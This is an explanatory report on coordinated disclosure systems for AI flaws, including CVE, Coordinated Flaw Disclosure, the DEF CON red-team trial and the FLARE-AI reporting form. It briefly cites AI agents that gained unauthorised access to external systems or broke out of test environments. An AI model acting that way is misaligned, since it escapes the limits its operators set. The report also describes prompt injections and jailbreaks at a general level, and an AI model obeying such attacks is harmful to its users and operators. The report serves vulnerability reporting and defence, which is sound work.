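# Coordinated Disclosure of AI Flaws and Incidents: An Independent Body or Voluntary Self-Governance?

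## What is coordinated disclosure, and what does the CVE system do?

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw in a product first tells those who can fix it, and the public learns of it after an agreed or fixed time. The practice comes from computer security, where it is a compromise between publishing at once, which gives attackers a method while every user is still exposed, and telling only the manufacturer, who may not care enough to fix the flaw. According to CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a handbook from a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, the process comes down to each person who learns of a vulnerability deciding who else to tell.

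Software has shared institutions for handling flaws. The best known is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability one identifier. AI has nothing of comparable reach. When a chatbot or an AI agent has a flaw or does damage, the company that built it still decides much of what follows, including whether anyone outside hears about it. One obvious remedy is a "CVE for AI". CVE does less than its reputation suggests, and whether to copy it for AI depends partly on what it does.

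### Flaws, hazards, incidents and near misses

People use several words loosely for things going wrong with AI. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines four of them. To see how they differ, suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines.

A flaw is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that makes it possible to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. If the chatbot would quote adult doses to anyone who asks about a child in Portuguese, it has a flaw, even if nobody has done so yet. The policy may be implicit, so the pharmacy need not have written down that children should get children's doses.

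A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. For example, a stranger might be able to make the chatbot reveal another customer's prescriptions by pasting in a certain string of text.

A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Suppose a pharmacist used to check the pharmacy chatbot's answers before they went out, but no longer does. The software hasn't changed, but the next bad answer will reach a customer. Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" in the same words and separate them by profession, since safety engineers tend to use the first term and security specialists the second. It is more useful to keep "vulnerability" for cases that involve an attacker, because the disclosure system for software developed around those cases.

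An incident is an event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation, such as when a parent follows the chatbot's advice and the child falls ill. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, such as when the parent repeats the advice to a pharmacist, who catches the error.

Flaws, vulnerabilities and hazards are conditions that can go unnoticed for years, while incidents and near misses are events. Coordinated disclosure was developed for conditions, mostly vulnerabilities. It offers an established routine for getting vulnerabilities fixed, but much less for investigating the causes of an event, such as a child being given the wrong dose.

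### One vulnerability, from discovery to public notice

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which adapts an international standard, divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The five roles are finder, reporter, vendor (the maker of the product), coordinator and deployer (whoever runs the product). One body may hold several roles, and CERT/CC has held all five at one time or another.

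In an invented case, a graduate student named Ines is testing a small program, made by a firm named Halden, that opens scanned documents. She finds that a file with a false page count causes the program to write outside the memory set aside for it, which would let an attacker run commands on any computer that opens the file. Ines is called the finder. She tests the flaw on her own machine only until she is sure it is real.

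Next, Ines needs to know where to send her report. Halden has published a vulnerability disclosure policy, a page that explains what researchers may test, how to report and what to expect in return. Five government-backed cybersecurity bodies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom describe what such a policy should contain in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They recommend a safe harbour, a promise that the company will treat good-faith research as authorised and will not pursue legal action over it. This matters to Ines because US anti-hacking law could otherwise apply to her research. They also suggest that a vendor acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two to three business days.

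Halden's engineers now validate the report. They open Ines's file, confirm that it makes the program fail, and judge how urgent the problem is compared with the others on their list. The vulnerability has been under embargo since Ines reported it, which means that she and Halden know about it but the public does not. Ines and Halden may negotiate the length of the embargo, or a standing policy may set it. If the embargo is too short, the vulnerability becomes public before a fix is ready. But CISA and its partners warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because an attacker may find the same vulnerability independently, and that a leak becomes more likely as more people know about it.

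Two other companies, however, have built Halden's code into their own products, one of which handles patient records for hospitals. Neither Halden nor Ines knows everyone who uses the code, so Ines turns to a coordinator and fills in a form at CERT/CC. As CERT/CC's *Case Handling* describes, she receives a tracking number, and the report is marked "pending" while the staff decide whether to take it on. Once they do, they work out which other vendors the problem affects, tell them privately and bring everyone into one discussion. CERT/CC asks each vendor whether the report describes a real vulnerability and, if the vendor thinks not, why not. It may also publish earlier than planned if there is significant evidence that attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability.

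Halden writes a patch and sends it to Ines, who confirms that her file no longer works. Halden's engineers also search for the same mistake elsewhere in their code. The vulnerability can receive its CVE identifier at any time during coordination, according to slides on CISA's process in Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026). Until publication, the identifier is a reserved number with no public information attached.

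On the agreed day, Halden, the two other companies, Ines and CERT/CC all publish. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* likewise aims for everyone involved to disclose simultaneously. If Halden went first, its notice would show attackers how to break into the hospital software before it had a patch. The notice describes the vulnerability, lists the affected versions, says how to get the fix and, if Ines wishes, credits her.

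Publishing a flaw still matters once a patch exists, because the hospitals, as deployers, have to install the patch. CERT/CC uses the term "silent fix" for a repair that a vendor ships without mentioning what it repairs, and warns in its guide that customers are far less likely to install one.

If Halden had ignored every message, a coordinator could still have published the flaw. CISA says it may disclose as early as 45 days after first trying to contact an unresponsive vendor, whether or not a patch exists. After asking and following up, publishing is about the most a coordinator can do, because it has no power to make Halden write a patch.

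### How CVE is built

In that story, CVE supplied only a number and a record. The catalogue dates from 1999, and its purpose has stayed modest. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the CVE programme identifies, defines and catalogues publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, with one record for each. The common number matters because, without it, Halden, a security scanner and a hospital's IT department might describe the same vulnerability in three ways, and nobody could be sure whether there was one problem or three.

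The US government pays for the CVE programme. The National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) funded it first, according to the CVE Foundation (2025), which argues against tying a global resource to a single government sponsor. CISA now funds it through a contract with a research centre that the MITRE Corporation operates. MITRE maintains the infrastructure and serves as secretariat to the CVE Board, which sets strategy. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August list attendees from Microsoft, Red Hat and Broadcom as well as CISA and NIST, so companies whose own products appear in the catalogue help to oversee it.

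Organisations other than CISA and MITRE write most of the entries. The CVE Program describes CISA and MITRE as heading separate hierarchies. Below them are "Roots", organisations such as Google and Japan's JPCERT/CC that recruit and manage others. ENISA has since become a Root under MITRE. At the bottom are the CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs, which assign identifiers and publish records. Each CNA has a defined scope. Nintendo, for instance, covers vulnerabilities in its own consoles and in the games it publishes for them. CNAs of last resort, including MITRE, handle products that no other authority covers.

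There were 23 CNAs in 2016. By March 31, 2026, there were 502 in 43 countries, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026). They include vendors, research groups, open-source projects, national response teams and bug bounty companies, which run programmes that pay people for reporting security holes. Joining is voluntary. One benefit the CVE Program advertises to prospective members is control over how information about a vulnerability is released, which is a real attraction for vendors.

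It also means that a vendor with CNA status makes the first decision on whether a report about its own product describes a vulnerability. CISA and its partners defend this arrangement by arguing that suppliers are best placed to assign identifiers for their own products, which is surely true as far as expertise goes. If the vendor rejects a report, the finder can dispute the decision and escalate it, and CyberScoop reports that a root authority can sanction CNAs below it that break the rules. These outside checks come only after the vendor has decided. This matters if CVE is used as the model for an independent body, because much of the system relies on companies reporting on themselves.

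A CVE record is a short entry that gives the identifier, a description, the affected products and versions, and links to public notices. CISA and its partners also ask CNAs to add a code from a standard list of weakness types, which identifies the root cause (in Halden's case, writing outside the allotted memory). They ask too for ratings under a common scoring system, which estimate how easy the vulnerability is to exploit and how bad the result would be. Many CNAs do not supply both. In May 2026, the CVE Program recognised 261 of its 500-odd members for doing so.

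The National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs separately from CVE, exists partly to fill such gaps. It takes in every CVE record. For years, NIST's analysts aimed to add to each one a severity score and a list of affected products in a form that other software can search. A hospital with ten thousand computers depends on these details to decide what to patch first. But NIST (2026) announced that from April 15 it would add them only to vulnerabilities that meet its priority criteria. It also stopped routinely giving its own severity score where the CNA had already supplied one. This avoids duplicated work, but it also means fewer outside checks on scores that often come from the vendor. NIST made both changes in response to a surge in submissions, driven partly by AI-assisted discovery. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports more than 67,000 new CVEs by mid-September,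 a year after the programme nearly lost its funding.

### Six separate functions

The CVE programme names vulnerabilities. A CNA has to decide whether a report describes one, but the programme does not investigate how the mistake came about or who was harmed by it. Nor does it order fixes or set deadlines for them. CERT/CC and, increasingly, CISA itself coordinate disclosure. Poireault (2026), in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*, reports that on September 17 CISA left the CERT/CC-built platform it had used since 2020 for one it manages itself.

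A proposal for a "CVE-style" system for AI might therefore mean any of several things, and they need not come together.

| Function | What it involves | Who does it for ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Receiving a report and acknowledging it | Vendors, CERT/CC, CISA, bug bounty companies |
| Routing | Working out who else has the problem and telling them | CERT/CC, CISA and other national response teams |
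| Identification | Giving the problem one number and one record | CVE, through its CNAs |
| Timing | Agreeing on an embargo and deciding when it ends | Finder and vendor, with a coordinator if there is one |
| Publication | Telling the public what is wrong and what to do | Vendors, finders and coordinators in their notices; CVE in its records |
| Investigation | Establishing the cause and, after an event, what happened | Mostly the vendor; coordinators check reports |

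Identification is the easiest of these functions to copy and probably the least contentious, since assigning a number to a flaw doesn't oblige anyone to act. An outside body would start to constrain companies once it controlled timing or investigation. To give an AI developer a thirty-day deadline, or demand its logs after an accident, an organisation would need powers that CVE has never had.

### Compulsory or voluntary, central or dispersed

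People arguing about AI also tend to conflate whether anyone has a duty to report with whether reports go to a shared body or to each company separately. These choices need separate justifications. A duty to report addresses the worry that companies will withhold bad news. Even if every company were willing to talk, there would still be a reason for a shared body, because a flaw in one company's model may also exist in others. All four combinations of these choices already exist, at least roughly.

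Most AI companies' own reporting channels are voluntary and dispersed. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic and OpenAI take reports through the bug bounty companies HackerOne and Bugcrowd respectively, while Google runs its own programme. Each of these three accepts reports only about that company's systems, and nobody is obliged to submit one.

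CERT/CC is voluntary and central, and so is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI has caused harm. Both accept reports about any company's system. CVE is also voluntary and central, though its catalogue depends on hundreds of separate contributors.

The nearest example of a compulsory but dispersed arrangement is CISA's directive BOD 20-01, which requires each US federal civilian agency to publish a security contact and a disclosure policy for its internet-facing systems. The example is imperfect because agencies must keep a channel open, but researchers use it voluntarily. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will put a similar duty on manufacturers of products with digital elements from December 11, 2027. A law requiring every AI company to publish its own incidents on its own website would be a purer example.

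The same Act also provides an example of compulsory, central reporting. TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox* notes that the Act's reporting rules have covered severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026. Manufacturers must send these reports to national response teams and to ENISA.

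## Why do AI flaws not fit the system built for software?

Some AI flaws do fit the system. CVE-2026-78379, published on August 25, 2026, covers a vulnerability in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a package for building AI agents. According to the record in the vulnerability database GCVE, an attacker could get an agent to run code without the human approval it normally needed. Like the flaw in Halden's document viewer, this is a mistake in a particular piece of code, with a list of affected versions and an update, version 0.8.5, that fixes it.

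There are many similar cases. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) lists several CVE identifiers for Microsoft's Copilot products. CIRCL, a vulnerability database, shows 32 vulnerabilities under the weakness type for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads.

The AI chipmaker NVIDIA thinks that CVE should generally cover the software around AI models, not the models themselves. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model is a file of numbers which other software loads and runs, and that exploitable mistakes sit in that other software. If a website passes visitors' text straight to its database and a visitor extracts private records, the fault is the website's, because the database did what it was built to do. Before giving a model a CVE identifier, NVIDIA would ask whether the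 model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. Its one possible exception is a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training, since people can identify and remove that specific file.

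The CVE Program's working group on AI broadly agrees. It told the CVE Board in October 2025 that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* likewise traces many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities to weaknesses found in most kinds of software.

In practice, it is unclear which AI flaws qualify for a CVE identifier. OpenAI (2025) assigns identifiers for its own products but excludes hallucinations, policy bypasses and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Yet Enginsight's *CVE-2026-4399* describes an identifier for a chatbot called Millie, which users could persuade to ignore its restrictions, and Debian's *CVE-2026-60086* describes one for a filter that let too many prompt injections through.

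NVIDIA is right about cases like Amazon's, and a "CVE for AI" that duplicated those records would be a waste. But its argument is about which flaws deserve a CVE number. Flaws in a model's own behaviour remain, and NVIDIA advises handling them in the design of the application, but developers can only do that once they know about the flaws.

### Where the software routine breaks down

Ines's file made Halden's program fail every time. A language model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, so an engineer who receives an honest report may be unable to reproduce the flaw. In August 2026, The Hacker News (2026) covered an attack on the Grok chatbot that worked in 40% of 20 attempts by the security company Adversa. An engineer who tried it once would probably have seen nothing wrong. The attack had no CVE identifier and no patch.

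Even a reproducible failure may not be worth reporting, because everyone expects models to make some mistakes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. A report of one missed email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may only reflect the filter's normal error rate. An easy way to get past the filter, however, is worth reporting. Some outputs are so bad that even a single one is worth reporting. Someone has to decide how much each report matters, and that decision is partly statistical.

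Whether an output is a flaw also depends on what the model is for. Nobody at Halden wanted the program to write outside its memory, so nobody needed a policy against it. By contrast, Cattell and colleagues compare Meta's Llama 2, which came with an extensive description of its intended behaviour, with a model that Mistral released for others to adapt. The same output could be a flaw in one and not in the other. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) raises the same difficulty with two cases in which lawyers filed court papers containing precedents that a chatbot had invented. There was no attacker, and it is unclear whether the inventions reflected the chatbot's known failure rate or a deeper problem that its developer should have disclosed.

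Vendors' policies don't settle such questions. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found 140 mentions of AI-specific vulnerabilities in vendors' disclosure policies, including 14 of prompt injection and 11 of jailbreaks. Vendors consistently accepted reports of some types of vulnerability and fairly often excluded others.

CVE records also rely on version numbers. A hospital, for example, reads a record to check whether it runs an affected version. But most people use AI models through a website or a programming interface, where the developer can change the model or its filters without users seeing a new version. After such a change, the finder may be unable to show that the flaw ever existed. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and even the user's location, but most reporting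 forms collect only the model's name. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve CVE identifiers for problems on its own servers. That makes sense if identifiers are meant to tell customers what to install, but it means a flaw that may have affected millions of people has no entry in the catalogue.

Halden's patch removed the vulnerability. An AI developer may instead retrain the model or put a filter in front of it, which often makes the bad behaviour rarer without ending it. Cattell and colleagues warn that a flaw can also return in a later version. It is then unclear when the developer fixed the flaw, and so when an embargo meant to last until the fix should end.

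Some attacks work on models from several developers at once. Halden's code had spread because two companies copied it, and a coordinator could look for others who had done the same. Models with no code in common can still share a weakness, so a coordinator may have to test each one. The finder now has to report such a flaw to every developer separately. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. These flaws are so widespread that they would not get an identifier under NVIDIA's second question. That may be sensible for a catalogue of specific, fixable mistakes, but the more developers a flaw affects, the more somebody needs to notify them all.

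Finally, software security assumes that an attacker exploits a system and that the system's operator is the victim. In a control incident, where an agent breaches its operator's limits without anyone directing it to, the AI system itself is the source of the problem. Pustozerova and colleagues describe security as protecting the AI system from malicious outsiders, and safety as protecting outsiders from the AI system. They cite recent incidents in which agents at OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to external systems. If an agent breaks in through a vulnerability in someone's server, that vulnerability can get a CVE identifier as usual, but patching the server doesn't fix the agent.

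An agent's behavior is also harder to describe in a report than a faulty file. It may involve hundreds of steps, including calls to other software, messages to other agents and notes to its own memory. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that EU law requires some operators to keep logs for at least six months, which may be too short for problems that develop slowly.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

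Cattell and colleagues want to keep the general structure of software disclosure but change what counts as reportable. In their scheme, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. This definition is narrower than one that includes unwritten policies, and it requires someone to write down the intent and scope.

They would do this in an extended model card, a longer version of the document in which a developer describes a model and its limits. In a section on intent, the developer would state what the system is for and, where possible, how well it performs. For example, the developer of a malware detector might state that it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files and misses 10% of malicious ones. In a section on scope, the developer would list known problems that it cannot or will not fix within the next year, so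 that nobody wastes time reporting them. The card would cover the whole system, including any filters, because a filter may block hate speech that the model behind it would produce.

One weakness is that a developer who promises little will have few flaws, so the proposal includes a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a model for some purpose, that purpose comes into scope even if the developer never intended it. The company would review common uses regularly, for example every three or six months. Cattell and colleagues leave the threshold open, suggesting only that it could be a percentage of users or a number of deployments. At first, each company would identify the common uses of its own models, though a shared or independent body might take over later. Until then, each company would decide when to expand the scope, even though it benefits from keeping it narrow.

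A finder would submit prompts and outputs and argue that they violate the card. The developer would check whether the samples support the report and then whether the behaviour is in scope. It could reject the report if it failed either check, or if the samples were statistically skewed. The finder could then appeal to an independent adjudication panel.

This panel matters more than its equivalent in software because the data needed to check a claim about a hosted model may exist only inside the company, whereas anyone with a copy of Halden's program can test Ines's claim. The panel could ask for that data and, if it is too sensitive to show the finder, examine it in private. It could also recommend telling the public about a harmful behaviour that falls outside the card. Cattell and colleagues expect finders and developers to settle the vast majority of cases without the panel.

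The last part is automated verification. Finders would submit their samples in a standard format, so a computer could run them again, confirm the behaviour and add them to the developer's tests. The system would repeat the tests on later versions to catch flaws that come back.

In a note for AI Village, a group that runs AI hacking events, Cattell described all this as the minimum change needed to reuse the CVE process. Cattell added that the paper doesn't discuss the drawbacks, mostly because nobody had tested the process.

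### The trial at DEF CON

The test was Generative Red Team 2, an event held in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open language model, running with a safety filter called WildGuard. They submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

Cattell and colleagues had planned for independent experts to settle disputes, but McGregor and colleagues describe a vendor panel drawn from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, with volunteers to help participants argue their cases. The event is therefore much better evidence of how a cooperative developer handles reports than of how independent adjudication works.

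The judges found each report needed something like a small peer review. They sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the participant had given one example of a known kind of failure instead of showing a pattern. To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a systematic flaw. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, so by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying the $50 prize for them. One security engineer, frustrated by the changing rules, kept talking to the judges, learned to build a statistical case and left with $2,350. So hackers can learn to write such reports, but this engineer had two days of personal coaching. McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed without that kind of contact.

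Automated verification partly worked. The software logged every prompt and output, which prevented participants from hiding failed attempts. But it gave them no way to mark which outputs were harmful, and the automatic scoring tools caused more confusion than they resolved. Whether an output was harmful was often a judgement call anyway, since it could depend on the user's purpose or on local law.

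While handling reports, the judges also discovered that WildGuard was more permissive than they had thought. They had expected it to guarantee a refusal when it detected a harmful request, but it only prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants had no way of knowing about it. Many of their reports were partly about how the organisers had connected the two components.

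The most worrying result concerned the model card, which claimed that OLMo supported all common uses. A policy researcher showed that the model readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The judges accepted the point and changed the card to exclude legal advice. This didn't change the model's answers, though McGregor and colleagues argue that it makes harm less likely among responsible users, and they may be right. Under the scheme's definition, the developer had removed a flaw by no longer promising that the model would avoid it. The common-use clause would have to prevent this, even when the developer is a company with more at stake than a research institute.

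### Twelve harmful answers in 200 tries

Suppose a finder named Tomas asks a hosted chatbot 200 questions about taking two medicines together, and it approves a dangerous combination 12 times. He wants an identifier for the flaw.

The panel would need to know how he chose the questions. If he asked one question 200 times, he has measured how often the chatbot gets that question wrong. If he asked 200 different questions, he may have picked the hardest. If he asked 2,000 and sent in the worst 200, the figure means little. A pharmacist would also have to confirm that all 12 answers are dangerous.

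The measured rate is 6%, and if the sample is fair, the true rate is probably between about 3.5% and 10%. Whether this result is news depends on the error rate given in the model card. If the developer claims 1%, it should expect two bad answers in 200, and chance would produce 12 or more in about one in a million tests. If it claims 5%, chance would produce 12 or more about 30% of the time, so Tomas has shown nothing new. If the card gives no rate, the panel has to decide how many dangerous answers are acceptable.

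If the developer's engineers repeat 20 of the tests and get no bad answers, they shouldn't close the case, because a chatbot with a true rate of 6% would pass all 20 about 29% of the time. If they repeated all 200 and got no bad answers, the chatbot would almost certainly have changed since Tomas used it. Because the chatbot has no visible version number, the identifier would have to refer to dates and to the website or interface he used. If rival chatbots make the same mistake, the panel must also choose between one identifier and several. One entry with a separate status for each developer seems best, since each developer has to fix the shared flaw in its own chatbot.

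Suppose the developer rejects the report because its card excludes medical advice, and Tomas appeals. The panel asks for usage figures in confidence and learns that 8% of conversations are about health. It rules that this is a common use, so the questions are in scope. It asks the model 1,000 new questions, has a pharmacist check the answers and finds 52 dangerous ones. The panel issues an identifier, records the rate and the dates, and keeps the questions for later tests.

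The developer adds a filter, and the next run produces six dangerous answers in 1,000. The panel changes the entry to "reduced" and leaves it open. If hardly anyone had used the chatbot for health questions, the panel could have upheld the rejection and still recommended a public warning.

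## What voluntary reporting channels exist, and how well do they connect?

No such panel exists, so Tomas would have to choose a channel himself. He could write to the developer, apply for a bug bounty, submit the case to a public database or contact a coordinator. Each channel has different readers, and few of them would have any obligation to him beyond their own policies.

### Reporting to the company

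Companies have good reason to want outside reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Anyone can report a flaw to a large AI developer, but they must first find the right address. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, according to Longpre and colleagues, and many AI researchers did not know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some people instead post jailbreaks on social media, where attackers can see them as soon as the developer can.

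Someone who reports a problem to the right company may still pick the wrong channel. Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories, accepts three of them in its bounty programme and handles harmful content separately. OpenAI has a bounty programme for vulnerabilities and a separate form for reporting content, and its channels sometimes cover the same problem.

Tomas's discovery involves no attacker, so it fits badly into three of the four company channels that Longpre and colleagues compared. Those three (Anthropic's channel, Google's channel and OpenAI's bounty programme) are for vulnerabilities, and they provide for coordination with other organisations and for public disclosure. The fourth, OpenAI's content form, is the only one meant for safety incidents, and it provides for neither. If Tomas used it, his report would probably go no further than OpenAI.

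In all of these cases, the company has few obligations beyond its own terms. It writes those terms, decides whether a report meets them and can change them. A finder who gets no answer can still go public or ask a coordinator for help, but without a safe harbour this may carry legal risk.

### Public incident databases

Tomas could instead send his case to a public database, the best known of which is the AI Incident Database. It covers events in which an AI system played a part in alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Anyone may submit a case, anonymously if they wish, and a public leaderboard ranks contributors to encourage more submissions. By October 2025, the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

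AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public. AVID (the AI Vulnerability Database) collects vulnerabilities and hazards. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that searches reputable news outlets for cases.

These databases do not all define an incident the same way. The AI Incident Database's definition includes near harm, so it covers the case of the pharmacist who caught the chatbot's wrong dose before a child took it. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, so its monitor could record the event as a hazard at most. The AI Incident Database also hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

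An entry may embarrass a developer into acting, but the developer has no duty to read it, let alone reply.

A more serious limit is that the databases depend heavily on the press. Journalists cover deaths, lawsuits and famous companies, but they are unlikely to hear about a family that gave a child the wrong dose of medicine after a private conversation with a chatbot. Near misses are even less likely to make the news, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI.

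Abraham and colleagues compared voluntary and compulsory reports of incidents involving self-driving cars, one of the few areas where a compulsory record exists. Companies that test these cars in California must report collisions within ten days and their total mileage every year, or face penalties. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded at most four self-driving incidents a month, while California recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive relationship. Allowing for delays in press coverage raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

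Part of this gap is to be expected, because a database of notable harms need not include every scraped bumper in California's records, and it also covers other places. Monthly counts this small are also noisy, so even a fair sample of the collisions would have matched the full record imperfectly. Still, the database's monthly totals would have been a poor guide to when collisions were rising or falling.

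The totals also don't account for how much people use a system. The number of self-driving incidents in the database stayed roughly flat from December 2020 to November 2024. Incidents per million miles driven appeared to fall, though the trend was not statistically significant. Chatbots have no comparable public usage figure, so a rise in reported harms could mean that chatbots have become more dangerous, that more people use them or that journalists have become more interested.

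The individual accounts are more useful than the totals. Abraham and colleagues read them and could identify Waymo's arrival on California's roads, the expansion of its rival Cruise, and Cruise's withdrawal, although already knowing the industry surely helped.

News outlets can also present summaries of press coverage as research. In early 2026, a blog post from the AI Incident Database summarized press reports and described deepfake-enabled fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, a headline in *The Guardian* called the post a study.

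### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems by what each accepts, what its form collects and what happens to a report afterwards. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, coordinators, bounty companies and universities. The security researchers among them tested early versions of a new form by reporting real flaws they had already found.

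The table gives the main results. The number of fields can vary within a form because some questions appear only after certain answers.

| Reporting system | Systems covered | Fields in form (required) | Anonymous reports? | Coordinates with others? | Allows public disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Its own | 9–20 (5) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty programme | Its own | 10–12 (8–9) | No | Yes | Yes |
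| OpenAI's content form | Its own | 12–15 (6–9) | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Its own | 7 (4) | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any | 23–29 (13) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Any | 28–45 (18–20) | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, on attacks against AI | Any | 53 (15) | No | Yes | No |
| AVID | Any | 13–19 (6) | No | No | Yes |
| Mozilla's AI bounty programme, 0DIN | Any | 10 (9) | No | Yes | Yes |
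| AI Incident Database | Any | 19 (7) | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC | Any | 10 (9) | No | No | Yes |
| OECD | Any | 29 (7) | No | Yes | Yes |

Only three of the 12 channels accept anonymous reports, which could deter employees from reporting their employer's product. Eight coordinate with other organisations, but that count seems to show which channels provide for coordination rather than how often it happens. It includes three channels run by AI companies, despite the lack of evidence that they pass reports to competitors.

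Eight systems accept reports about any company's AI. Of these, only CERT/CC, Mozilla and the OECD both coordinate and allow public disclosure. Among the three, only CERT/CC accepts anonymous reports, but it only takes reports of vulnerabilities, so Tomas again can't use it.

Finders, who fill in the forms, told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted something short and simple, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce a flaw and decide how urgent it was. The length of the forms reflects this disagreement. OpenAI's has 7 fields, which suits finders, while MITRE's has 53, which is better for the analysts who read the reports. Finders who report to several organisations often have to enter much the same information each time.

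Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to. Recipients of reports said they need to know this to set priorities. Without this information, a developer might leave a report in a queue for two weeks while the method circulates online.

### FLARE-AI: one report for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to spare finders this repetition. It is an open-source website where anyone can write one report about any general-purpose AI system and send it to several organisations.

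Tomas would first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. If he answers no to all three, FLARE-AI treats the problem as a hazard and skips the questions about attackers. If he answers yes to the third, the submission ends and the site directs him to the appropriate authorities, because possessing such material can be a crime even when it is kept as evidence. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this.

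Next, Tomas describes the flaw. He must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. When he names the chatbot, the site links to the policies its answers may have violated. The site then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read, so nobody has to retype it.

Tomas can download this file and send it himself. He can also choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases, with the likely ones already selected. FLARE-AI is designed to send them the report through direct software connections or official email addresses.

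This last step is still mostly a plan. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre launched the site on July 1 as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes a connection to CERT/CC, whose staff would review reports and contact other affected companies where warranted.

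Neither account gives usage figures. Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on reporting rates and handling speed to future research. The trial sessions helped them fix confusing terms and missing answer options, but this shows only that the form became easier to use. They also scored FLARE-AI against the 12 existing systems and found that it collects 22 kinds of information, just ahead of the OECD's 21. FLARE-AI's designers chose the criteria, so this is weak evidence that it is better.

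Even if every recipient were connected, FLARE-AI would handle only part of the work. It selects recipients based on what the finder enters. If Tomas has tested only one chatbot, he doesn't know whether its rivals approve the same combination of medicines, and he can't find out from the form. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon, who advised the project, says finders generally spot a problem in one system but don't check every other company for it. A coordinator would have to do that checking. And if five developers receive the report on the same day, somebody still has to get them to agree on when to publish.

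FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports. This gives finders control over who sees their work and avoids creating a collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal. But it also means FLARE-AI cannot detect when 40 people have reported the same problem, or send a reminder when a developer has not replied for a month. It also cannot make recipients respond. Filing a report there does not meet a company's legal duties, because FLARE-AI does not prepare submissions for regulators such as the EU's AI Office.

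### Sharing among companies and governments

All these channels depend on someone noticing a problem and choosing to report it. When an AI agent breaks out of a test environment, the developer's own staff may be the only people who know. The channels meant for that kind of information connect companies with each other or with governments.

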